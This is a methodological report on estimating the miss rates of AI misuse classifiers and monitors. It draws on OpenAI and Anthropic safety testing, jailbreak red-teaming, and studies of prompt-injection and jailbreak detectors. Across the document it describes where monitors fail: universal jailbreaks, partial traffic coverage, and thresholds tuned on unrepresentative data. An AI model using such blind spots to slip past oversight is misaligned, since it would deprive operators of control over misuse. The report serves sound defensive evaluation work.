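To make synthetic prompts, a developer gives a language model a policy or a few examples and asks for many variations. This is cheap and avoids showing users' conversations to outsiders. But developers often build the classifier from the same policy, so the classifier and the test both leave out whatever the policy's writers didn't think of. The model will probably also write harmful requests that are easy to recognise, with the purpose stated in a single message. Both tendencies make the measured miss rate too low. The measured rate can instead be too high if the developer asks for rare and difficult kinds of misuse, because these then make up a far larger share of the test set than of real traffic.

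OpenAI's tests of its own models give a rough idea of the size of the difference. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a system card is a document that describes a model's safety tests), OpenAI reports how often three models responded safely to two sets of cybersecurity prompts. One set came from real conversations with identifying details removed, and the other was synthetic. Subtracting from 100% gives the share of unsafe responses:

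| Model | Unsafe, real prompts | Unsafe, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.2% | 1.3% |

All three models did worse on the real prompts, by factors of 1.7 to 4.9. The newest models also rank differently on the two sets, but those differences are small and may be due to chance. These errors were made by the models themselves, not by a classifier. OpenAI selected challenging prompts and warns that the sets don't represent ordinary use. Both sets also mix legitimate and disallowed requests, so a difference in the mix may explain part of the gap.

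Expert-written prompts differ from real misuse in a less predictable way. A virologist uses the correct technical terms, which a classifier can easily recognise, whereas a novice may describe the same procedure vaguely. But a virologist can also phrase a dangerous question as a legitimate researcher would, which makes it harder to detect. Whether expert-written prompts lead to an overestimate or an underestimate of the miss rate therefore depends partly on who the real offenders are. The threat model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers both novices who want to make a known biological weapon and experts who want to modify one.

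Outside experts may also disagree with the operator about what counts as misuse. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with requests that SecureBio thought should be refused. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safeguarded system refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17.1% may not all be misses under OpenAI's policy, and SecureBio had noted when testing the predecessor that answers counted as non-refusals can vary considerably in risk. The 82.9% also includes requests that the model itself declined, so it isn't a classifier's sensitivity.

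### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. After red-teaming Claude models for a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because the agency had to keep some information secret and the company had to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from the NNSA's examples.

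The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but these three figures determine the proportions. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

accuracy = 0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 1 − 0.052h.

Setting this equal to 0.962 gives h = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the share lies between 71% and 75%.

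The interval for the miss rate also depends on the total number of prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The Wilson interval for the miss rate would then be roughly 3% to 9%. However, no whole-number counts out of 300 match all three published percentages. The smallest total above 300 that can match them is 312, with 12 misses, and it gives almost the same interval.

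The classifier produced no false positives, but it was tested on only about 80 benign prompts. By the rule of three, it could still flag up to 3.7% of similar benign conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% error rate as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected this to harmful conversations labelled benign.

The range of 3% to 9% allows only for random error, and there are reasons to think the miss rate for real misuse is higher. Anthropic describes its synthetic data as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and actual traffic as "more complex and surprising". The classifier was based on indicators from the NNSA, and the test prompts on examples from the same agency, so any route to a weapon that the NNSA overlooked or kept classified would be missing from both.

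Anthropic also ran the test in rounds, each time showing the NNSA the classifier's results and refining the approach in response. It does not say whether each round used new prompts. If it reused prompts, the final figures would be too favourable. Suppose the classifier at first missed 20 of the 219 harmful prompts, and the developers then added rules that caught 9 of those 20 but nothing else. The measured miss rate would fall from 9.1% to 5.0%, but the rate for new prompts would still be 9.1%. Axios reported that Anthropic used the same material for training and testing, but Axios seems to have confused the list of indicators with the test prompts, so its report is weak evidence.

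Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and concluded that it worked well there too. The only errors Anthropic describes are false alarms. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless because it had more context. This kind of review can reduce false alarms but not the miss rate, since it only covers conversations the classifier has already flagged. It could even increase the miss rate by clearing a true case.

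Rechecking the flagged cases revealed the false alarms. Missed cases are never flagged, so the deployment results leave the miss rate unknown.

### Red-team attempts

Red-team attempts are usually harder to detect than an average request. OpenAI's biology tests show how much harder they can be for the models themselves. The tests compare challenging prompts from experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety against a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts that resemble real traffic. The figures below for the first and third models come from the ChatGPT agent card, and the rest come from the GPT-5 card, which reports results on the same two sets.

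| Model | Unsafe, red-teamers' prompts | Unsafe, prompts resembling traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT agent | 12.1% | 3.1% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7.9% | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2.0 |

The gap would probably be even larger in real traffic, because OpenAI filtered the second set to keep mostly dangerous and ambiguous requests. The unsafe rate on red-team prompts overstates how often the models fail with ordinary users, and the same is presumably true of classifiers.

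Some red-teamers also have advantages that offenders lack. The UK government's AI Security Institute could read OpenAI's policy text and the reasoning of its monitors while attacking an early version of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. It found seven universal attacks, which work for many different prohibited requests. But red-teamers may also spend less time than offenders would. The testing company FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the same product, while OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone who wanted to cause severe harm would have to keep probing for weeks or months. A test set built from short campaigns may contain none of the attacks that a longer effort would produce.

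After red-teamers report a successful attack, developers fix the weakness. OpenAI patched all seven of the universal attacks. Rerunning the same attacks then tests whether the fixes work, and the miss rate should be near zero even if an eighth attack would be easy to find. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the card, objects that it is unclear after the repairs how hard new vulnerabilities are to find. One remedy is to reserve some attackers for testing. For its tests of GPT-6 Astra's own refusals, OpenAI took half of the adversarial prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

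### Earlier misses and OpenAI's biology monitors

Developers often save the cases that a classifier misses and use them to test its successor. Suppose an old classifier missed 10 of 100 true cases, and the new one catches 7 of those 10 and all of the other 90. The new classifier's miss rate is 3%, but on a test set of earlier misses it is 30%. The test set also can't be used to check whether the new classifier misses cases that the old one caught, because it contains no such cases.

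Training on the earlier misses can reverse the error, making the estimated miss rate too low. Suppose that only 4 of the 10 misses were discovered, and that the new classifier was trained on those 4 and now catches them but still misses the other 6. Its miss rate is 0% on the known misses but 6% on all 100 cases.

Earlier misses made up part of the test set for one of OpenAI's biology monitors. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software, in July 2025, two monitors checked its conversations. A fast topical classifier decided whether the content concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model, the reasoning monitor, judged whether a response belonged to a prohibited category. The prohibited content included help with weapons and "high-risk dual-use" assistance, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone create or spread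 a dangerous organism. OpenAI tested the two monitors on different data:

| Monitor | True cases | Source of the test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything related to biology | Prompts and responses representing real traffic, with synthetic labels | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | High-risk dual-use or weapons content | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases, all labelled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

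The true cases in the first test set, which sounds the more realistic of the two, are biology conversations, most of which must have been harmless. Its recall of 0.960 means that the topical classifier missed 4% of those conversations, not 4% of misuse. If traffic contained 100,000 biology conversations, 100 of them misuse, the classifier would miss 4,000 conversations at that rate, and those could include all of the misuse or none of it. It may miss fewer than 4% of blatant weapons requests, because they are plainly about biology, but far more than 4% of requests that use code words or describe an organism without naming it. OpenAI also chose a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95, so the 0.960 reflects that target.

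The reasoning monitor's test does concern dangerous content, but its recall of 0.838 isn't the sensitivity on traffic either, because OpenAI picked the examples for their difficulty. Suppose half of the true cases in the test set were earlier misses, of which the monitor caught 77.6%, and half were borderline cases, of which it caught 90%. These figures are invented, but their average is 83.8%. Suppose also that it catches 99% of plain requests, which the test set leaves out. If real misuse is 90% plain, 8% borderline and 2% jailbreaks like the earlier misses, the miss rate on traffic is

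0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.224 = 2.1%.

If such a jailbreak has spread, and real misuse is 10% plain, 10% borderline and 80% jailbreaks, the miss rate is 19.0%. The measured 16.2% could therefore be far too high or somewhat too low. If plain requests make up much of real misuse, it is more likely to be too high than too low. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the recall of the whole system, since each applies to a different set of cases.

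Another test of OpenAI's monitoring gave a much better result. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the ChatGPT agent monitors and reprinted their recall figures without retesting. Red-teamers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan then submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts, which OpenAI sorted into six groups by method. OpenAI examined ten examples from each group. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors, so it missed none of the real cases.

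The true miss rate could be well above zero even though the monitor missed none of the 58 cases. The ten examples in each group used a similar method, so the monitor might tend to catch all of them or none. If each group counts as a single observation, the sample has only six cases, and the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, which is compatible with the 16.2% measured on the harder test set. Applying the rule of three to all 58 cases gives an upper limit of about 5%, but this is a mistake because the rule assumes the cases are independent. In separate testing of GPT-5, the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, though OpenAI expected that anyone developing it would have triggered numerous flags.

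### Confirmed cases from real traffic

Confirmed misuse from traffic is useful because real users wrote it, but it includes only the cases that someone found. If an operator finds cases only through its classifier's flags and then tests the same classifier on them, the measured sensitivity is 100% by construction.

Adding cases from other sources reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an operator has 100 confirmed cases, of which 80 came from its classifier's flags and 20 from outside tips, and the classifier had also flagged 12 of the 20. The classifier's sensitivity is 92% on the whole collection but 60% on the tips alone. The tips are probably the better guide, although people mostly report misuse that has become visible. Kane made the same complaint about the studies of drivers whom the police had already arrested.

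How cases are selected matters even when experts check every case afterwards. In its cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.4, OpenAI selected some prompts that a classifier had flagged and found others by embedding-based clustering, which groups texts of similar meaning. OpenAI was testing how the model responded, and a classifier's flags are a sensible way to find difficult requests for that purpose. But an evaluator who used the flagged prompts to test the classifier itself, or another one built from similar data, would underestimate the miss rate. Clustering could add dangerous conversations that no classifier had flagged, if they resembled known ones.

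### Planted cases

A planted case is a misuse attempt that the operator stages and sends through the live system as an ordinary user would. The operator knows how many cases it planted, so it can count the misses without searching millions of conversations.

Planting also tests parts of the system that an offline test leaves out. For example, Anthropic's nuclear classifier monitored only a percentage of traffic. If that percentage were 10% (Anthropic has not published it) and the classifier caught 94.8% of the misuse it examined, the monitoring would still miss 90.5% of misuse conversations. A planted test would reveal this. If people review the flags, it also matters to keep the test secret from them, because they may look more carefully when they expect test cases.

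Anthropic's announcement describes something close to a planted test. Some of the company's red-teamers, who did not know that the nuclear classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This shows that it could detect such prompts in live traffic. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, so a miss rate can't be calculated even for the red-teamers. Their prompts were also concerning on purpose, and they had no reason to hide from a classifier they didn't know about, whereas an offender who has read the announcement does.

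OpenAI tested its process for banning users by running two days of traffic from the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent through it. The process placed every active red-teamer in the queue for human review, and staff then banned the accounts. The miss rate per account was zero. But OpenAI had asked these people to attack the system, and each of them may have made many attempts. If a classifier flags 20% of a user's misuse conversations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A process that catches nearly every user who makes 20 attempts could therefore miss 80% of those who make only one.

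The main limitation of planted cases is that somebody has to write them. If the planters use synthetic prompts, the test measures how the live system handles synthetic prompts. Planted accounts may also look unusual, for example because they are new or staff use them from the company's own network, which can affect any safeguard that considers the whole account. The operator should also remove planted cases from its records before estimating prevalence or precision. If 10 of 100 flags on real traffic are misuse, precision is 10%, but adding 50 flagged planted cases would make it appear to be 40%.

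### Newer figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 cards describe more elaborate monitoring but don't always report its recall. The GPT-5.4 card describes a two-tier monitor for cybersecurity, similar to the biology system, without giving its recall. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This figure measures the volume of blocked activity and can't be converted into a miss rate. If the older safeguards already caught more than 10% of misuse, the new ones couldn't catch ten times as much of the same misuse, so a tenfold increase would also require more misuse attempts, a wider definition of what to block, or more false alarms.

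The GPT-6 Astra card describes a new test set for the misuse monitors that combines borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators that the company wants to be sure of catching, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet observed in traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity and other employees validated the examples. OpenAI evaluates the two tiers together on this set and describes the reasoning monitor as comparable to the one it used for GPT-5.5.

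Testing the tiers together improves on the 2025 tests, because a case that the first tier fails to pass on now counts as a miss. The mixture is also a harder test than a set of clear synthetic requests. But it isn't a sample of real misuse, and its ingredients affect the measured miss rate differently. Borderline cases tend to raise it. The investigators' cases lower it if a monitor's flags led the investigators to them, and raise it if they are known misses. The synthetic examples could raise or lower it, depending on how well the developers imagined misuse they had never seen. Separate results for each ingredient would let an outsider apply different weights, as with the three kinds of misuse in the case-mix example.

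### Judging the tests as medical studies

QUADAS-2, which Penny Whiting and colleagues published in 2011, is a standard tool for judging studies of medical tests. Users rate a study's risk of bias as low, high or unclear in each of four domains: how the investigators selected patients, how they ran the test under study, how they established who had the disease, and whether all patients went through the same procedure and appeared in the results. For the first three domains, users also rate applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, test and definition of disease match the reader's question.

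The tool needs little adaptation for misuse classifiers. The following ratings of bias treat the miss rate for real misuse as the quantity of interest:

| Domain | Anthropic's nuclear classifier | OpenAI's topical classifier | OpenAI's reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of cases | High: synthetic prompts, about 73% of them harmful | Low, if the sample represents traffic as described | High: chosen for difficulty |
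| Running the classifier | High: developers refined it between rounds of testing | Unclear: OpenAI apparently set the threshold on the test data | Unclear: developers may have trained it on the earlier misses |
| Reference standard | High: NNSA reviewers saw the classifier's results | Unclear: synthetic labels | Probably low: biology experts labelled every example |
| Flow and timing | Unclear: no exact counts, and no account of which round the figures come from | Unclear: no counts | Unclear: no counts |

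In medical research, whoever decides a patient's true status should not know the test result, and the entry on NNSA reviewers reflects this rule. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the intended labels. A reviewer who sees a low score next to a doubtful prompt may more readily accept that the prompt was benign, which would remove a miss from the count. The effect is probably small when the prompts are clear and larger when they are ambiguous.

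The topical classifier has the best rating for selection but the worst for applicability. Its test may measure recall for biology conversations quite accurately, but an evaluator who wants to know how much misuse the classifier misses needs a different set of true cases. Applicability is also a serious concern for the nuclear classifier, because few real offenders are likely to write like the synthetic prompts. The reasoning monitor has a similar problem, because few real cases are likely to resemble the ones its predecessor failed on.

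The nuclear classifier and the reasoning monitor are both rated at high risk of selection bias, but the rating doesn't indicate the direction of the bias. The synthetic prompts probably make the nuclear classifier's 5.2% miss rate too low, while the hard cases probably make the monitor's 16.2% too high. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show which system misses more real misuse.

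## Specificity, benign test data and the choice of threshold

Benign test data do not affect the miss rate measured at a fixed threshold, but operators usually use benign data to choose the threshold. They decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, find the threshold that meets this limit on a set of benign conversations, and accept the resulting miss rate. If those conversations score lower than real users' benign conversations, the threshold will produce too many false alarms on real traffic. The operator will have to raise it to stay within the limit, and the classifier will then miss more cases than the test measured.

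Anthropic chose thresholds for its first constitutional classifiers in roughly this way. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and selected those that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn queries and flag at most 5% of single-turn queries. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, they could add at most 5 percentage points of false alarms. With other benign sets, the same procedure could have produced different thresholds, and so a different miss rate for the same classifiers.

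### From a false alarm budget to a miss rate

Suppose that benign conversations have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that misuse has the same distribution with mean 4. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a threshold t,

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 4).

A budget of 0.1% false alarms requires t = 3.09, which gives a miss rate of Φ(−0.91), or about 18%. Suppose real benign conversations have a mean score of 0.5, perhaps because they include more questions about security than the test prompts did.

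| Benign data | Threshold | False alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, mean 0 | 3.09 | 0.10% | 18% |
| Real traffic, mean 0.5, same threshold | 3.09 | 0.48% | 18% |
| Real traffic, mean 0.5, budget restored | 3.59 | 0.10% | 34% |

The operator gets about 4,800 false alarms per million conversations instead of the 1,000 it planned for. If it raises the threshold to get back to 1,000, the miss rate nearly doubles, although the misuse hasn't changed. If the published figures were 18% misses at 0.1% false alarms, the operator couldn't achieve both on its own traffic.

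The operator can also make the opposite mistake. If the mean is 0.5 in the test set and 0 in real traffic, the operator sets the threshold at 3.59 and misses 34% of misuse. That miss rate is accurate for the threshold, but the operator is using only about a sixth of its false alarm budget. Using the full budget would lower the miss rate to 18%.

Even benign conversations from the right population give an unreliable threshold if there are too few of them. Suppose the operator has 1,000 and sets the threshold just below the highest score, so that the classifier flags one. The highest of 1,000 scores varies a lot from sample to sample, so the true miss rate would be between 11% and 45% in nine samples out of ten. With 100,000 benign conversations and 100 false alarms, the range would be 17% to 20%.

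Benign conversations are much easier to find than misuse because they make up almost all traffic. An operator can therefore set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a large random sample of traffic without anybody labelling the sample. The few cases of misuse in the sample push the threshold up slightly, which at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 raises the miss rate in the example from 18% to 19%. The operator has to repeat this process because benign traffic also changes. For example, news about the Middle East caused false alarms in Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured their refusal rates on production traffic from the first week after deployment, which may not be typical of later weeks.

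### Easy and hard benign data

Most benign traffic is easy to classify, because a request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet has little in common with misuse. Benign conversations that share the subject and vocabulary of misuse, such as those about security courses or biology coursework, are harder to classify.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested 16 classifiers for detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. False alarm rates ranged from 0.1% to 1.9% on an easy benign test set of ordinary coding prompts. They ranged from 4.7% to 25.5% on a hard benign set of expert-labelled legitimate security questions, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses.

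The false alarm rate on traffic depends on the mix of easy and hard benign conversations, so it can't be measured on one kind alone. Suppose that 95% of benign conversations are easy, with a mean score of 0, and 5% are hard, with a mean of 2. At a threshold of 3.09, the classifier flags 0.1% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, or 0.78% overall. Nearly nine in ten false alarms come from the hard conversations. To reduce the overall rate to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 4.06, which increases the miss rate from 18% to 53%. Setting the threshold to flag 0.1% of hard conversations would increase the miss rate to 86%.

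A random sample of traffic contains easy and hard benign conversations in their true proportions, so it is the right data for setting an overall limit on false positives. Easy data can show that a classifier won't disturb most users, while hard data can show whether it detects misuse or merely the subject of security or biology, and how often it would interrupt people who work in those fields. An operator may want a separate limit for these people, since a classifier with an overall false positive rate of 0.1% can still flag 2% of their conversations, as in the example.

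Hard benign prompts that developers write themselves may also differ from real users' hard conversations. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines detectors for prompt injection, which is text in a document or message that tries to override an AI system's instructions. This is a different problem from a user's own misuse, but the detectors depend on a threshold in the same way. The benchmark has 1,472 hard benign prompts, of which 600 were written for the purpose and 872 were selected by topic from public collections of instructions and conversations. Two people audited 200 of the prompts and agreed on whether they were benign in 199 cases, so labelling errors can't explain much of the following result.

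The best of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts, 48% of purpose-written hard benign prompts and 31% of hard benign prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim then added 419 purpose-written hard prompts to the training data. The false alarm rate fell to 0.1% on the purpose-written test prompts but stayed at 31% on the public ones. A developer who tested only on purpose-written prompts would have thought the problem was solved. If 5% of an operator's traffic resembled the public prompts, false alarms on that portion alone would amount to about 1.6% of all traffic, or about 16 times a limit of 0.1%.

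### Curated prompts and real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how a threshold set on curated benign prompts performs on real ones. On four open chat models, they tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler baseline that uses only the text. The true cases were twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set one group of thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and another using about 1,000 real user prompts from the ToxicChat collection, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate with each.

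On 500 other ToxicChat prompts, the Dolly thresholds gave one detector, MTK, false alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, they gave rates above the 5% limit in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also did better than the Dolly ones, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

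Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms close to the budget but usually increased the misses. The results for a linear probe, the simplest of the internal detectors, show how much. The miss rates are averages over the twelve families:

| Chat model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Missed, Dolly threshold | Missed, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Missed, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
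|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 12.0% | 31.7% | 58.4% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 23.5% | 49.4% | 71.4% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 23.5% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

A developer who tested the Llama-2 probe with Dolly alone would report that it misses about 5% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. With real users, it misses about 30% at the same false alarm rate. This is partly because the developers' reference data also included Dolly prompts, though not the same ones, so the probe had learned what benign Dolly prompts look like and gave them low scores. Any operator that takes its benign test data from the same source as its benign training data risks underestimating its miss rate in the same way.

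The effect can also go the other way. For HiddenDetect on the Mistral model, the Dolly threshold gave only 2.6% false alarms on ToxicChat. Using real prompts lowered the threshold, and the share of attacks the detector caught rose from 3.7% to 9.4%. The chat models in this study are small and fairly old, and the detectors are research methods, so the changes may differ in size for the classifiers that large companies use.

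Borrowed benign data caused a larger overestimate of the miss rate in a study of AI agents. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested detectors in applications that weren't used in training. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign material, taken either from the new application or from the training applications. A simple text filter caught 87% of successful attacks when the benign data came from the new application but only 38% when it came from the training applications, so its miss rate rose from 13% to 62%. The probe that they recommend changed in the opposite direction, catching 74% with the new application's data and 82% with the borrowed data. An evaluator therefore can't assume that borrowed benign data will always make the miss rate look too low.

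Differences between subjects can affect both false alarm rates and detection rates. *PIDS-Bench* also includes 250 benign prompts and 250 attacks in each of four fields. At a fixed threshold, a classifier based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of benign legal text but no benign medical text, and caught 96.8% of the attacks in legal language. To reduce these false alarms, an operator of a legal service would have to raise the threshold and miss more attacks. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned language model, flagged only 2.9% of the benign code examples but caught just 43.5% of the attacks in that field, compared with at least 99% in the other three. Benign data could not have revealed this drop in detection, because the change was in the attacks. DistilBERT's false alarm rate on legal text averaged 25.4% over five training runs, but the standard deviation was 19.8 points, so the average is a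 poor guide to any one trained model.

### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Developers often summarise a classifier's performance by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of misuse flagged against the share of benign conversations flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

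In the example with normal scores, the area is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998. Moving the benign mean to 0.5 lowers the area only slightly, to Φ(3.5/√2), or 0.993, but raises the miss rate at a 0.1% budget from 18% to 34%. The area changes so little because it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. A classifier that caught nothing within the budget could still have an area of 0.999.

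Two classifiers with the same area can also have very different miss rates. If one scores 90% of misuse above every benign conversation and scores the other 10% no differently from benign text, its area is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it misses about 10% of misuse at a 0.1% budget. A second classifier, whose benign and misuse scores are normally distributed with means 2.33 standard deviations apart, also has an area of 0.95 but misses 78% of misuse at the same budget.

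*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made this argument about privacy attacks used to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It recommended reporting the share of true cases caught at a fixed, very low false alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that this region is visible. One of the attacks it examined caught no true cases at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

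Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem in jailbreak detectors. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average area under the curve of any combination, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at the 1% false alarm limit. For one family of attacks, its area was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% limit. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of these attacks scored just below the threshold, so a small change in the benign data could have let MTK catch them all.

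Restricting the area to low false alarm rates helps, but readers still need to know which benign data the developers used. Shire and Kim report that DeBERTa has a larger total area than DistilBERT (0.9983 against 0.9974) but a smaller one below a 10% false alarm rate (0.850 against 0.937). They also report that DeBERTa caught 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary benign prompts. With that catch rate, its area below a 10% false alarm rate would be at least 0.886 as a share of the maximum (0.9 × 0.984), which is more than the reported 0.850. So the two results can't come from the same data and the same calculation.

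The area also depends on how easy the benign cases are to tell from attacks. In the usual test, the standard probe had a median area of 0.99, but a formula that used only seven facts about position and length, and none about content, scored 0.96 to 0.98. When Kale and Vishwanath compared attacked conversations with clean versions of the same conversations at the same point, the probe's median area fell to 0.87.

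### Choosing and scoring on the same sample

Choosing a threshold because it works well on a sample, and then reporting the result on that same sample, makes the classifier look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator has 50 misuse cases and sets the threshold just below their lowest score. The measured miss rate is 0% by construction. But a new case from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51, so it has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lowest, and the expected miss rate is about 2%. Similarly, a threshold just above the highest of 1,000 benign scores gives no false alarms in the sample but an expected false alarm rate of about 0.1% on new conversations.

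Shire and Kim chose one set of thresholds using the hard benign prompts themselves, to see how well the detectors could perform with information no operator would have. They correctly treat the results as an upper bound. Even with this advantage, DistilBERT caught only 78.9% of attacks when Shire and Kim limited its false alarms on those prompts to their chosen targets.

Separate samples don't help if the evaluator chooses the threshold by a standard that ignores the operator's false alarm budget. A common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. In the example with normal scores, if half the test cases are misuse, this threshold is close to 2, where both the miss rate and the false alarm rate are about 2.3%. An operator with a 0.1% false alarm budget needs a higher threshold, at which the miss rate would be 18%. Shire and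 Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on a set in which about half the examples were attacks. In five training runs of DeBERTa, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the F1 score hardly changed, so the balanced test set gave little indication of where the threshold should be.

Kramár and colleagues put an explicit price on each kind of error. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, and drew the test data from different sources. For example, the easy benign prompts were about other subjects than coding in validation and only about coding in the test. At first they gave false alarms on easy prompts a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 1. They found the miss rates extremely high and raised the weight for misses to 5. The results for the probe they selected were:

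| Test data | Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign prompts | False alarms | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Hard benign prompts | False alarms | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Misses | 39.4% | 26.3% |

They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy that did best in validation, so the two columns may describe different copies. But changing the threshold alone can produce differences of this size. In the example with normal scores, the threshold that minimises 50 × false alarm rate + w × miss rate is 2 + ln(50/w)/4. Raising w from 1 to 5 lowers the miss rate from 15% to 8%.

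The weighted sum does not indicate the miss rate. Converted to an average, this probe's test error was 0.9% under the first weighting and 2.6% under the second, although the probe missed about twice as many short attack requests under the first. The error was lower under the first weighting because that formula gave misses very little weight.

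## Verification bias: when mostly flagged conversations are checked

An operator with a deployed classifier can try to measure the miss rate on its own traffic, which contains real cases in their real proportions, at the threshold actually in use. But reviewers have to determine which conversations are misuse, and they can read only a small fraction of them. They spend most of their time on flagged conversations, where they find misuse far more often.

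Suppose reviewers check all 1,090 flagged conversations in the million-conversation example and confirm the 90 cases of misuse. They check only 50 unflagged conversations, all reported by users, and find 2 more cases. The operator now knows of 92 true cases, of which the classifier missed 2, so the miss rate appears to be 2/92, or about 2%. The true rate is 10%, because the classifier also missed 8 cases in conversations that nobody checked.

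This error is called verification bias. It arises when the classifier's own result affects which conversations reviewers check, and the evaluator calculates the miss rate as if the checked conversations were all of them. If reviewers check a share c₁ of the misuse that the classifier flagged and a share c₀ of the misuse that it missed, then

apparent odds of a miss = true odds of a miss × c₀/c₁.

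In the example, the true odds are 10 to 90, c₀ is 0.2 and c₁ is 1, so the apparent odds are 2 to 90. Verification bias has the opposite effect on specificity, making it look too low. The classifier had flagged 1,000 of the 1,048 benign conversations that reviewers checked, so its specificity appears to be 4.6% when it is really 99.9%.

Unlike spectrum bias, verification bias can occur even when all kinds of misuse are equally hard to detect. If the classifier had the same 10% chance of missing every true case, reviewers who checked only flagged conversations would still see none of the misses. The two biases can also occur together. The 2 misses that users reported were probably easier to notice than the other 8, so they are a poor guide to what the classifier tends to miss.

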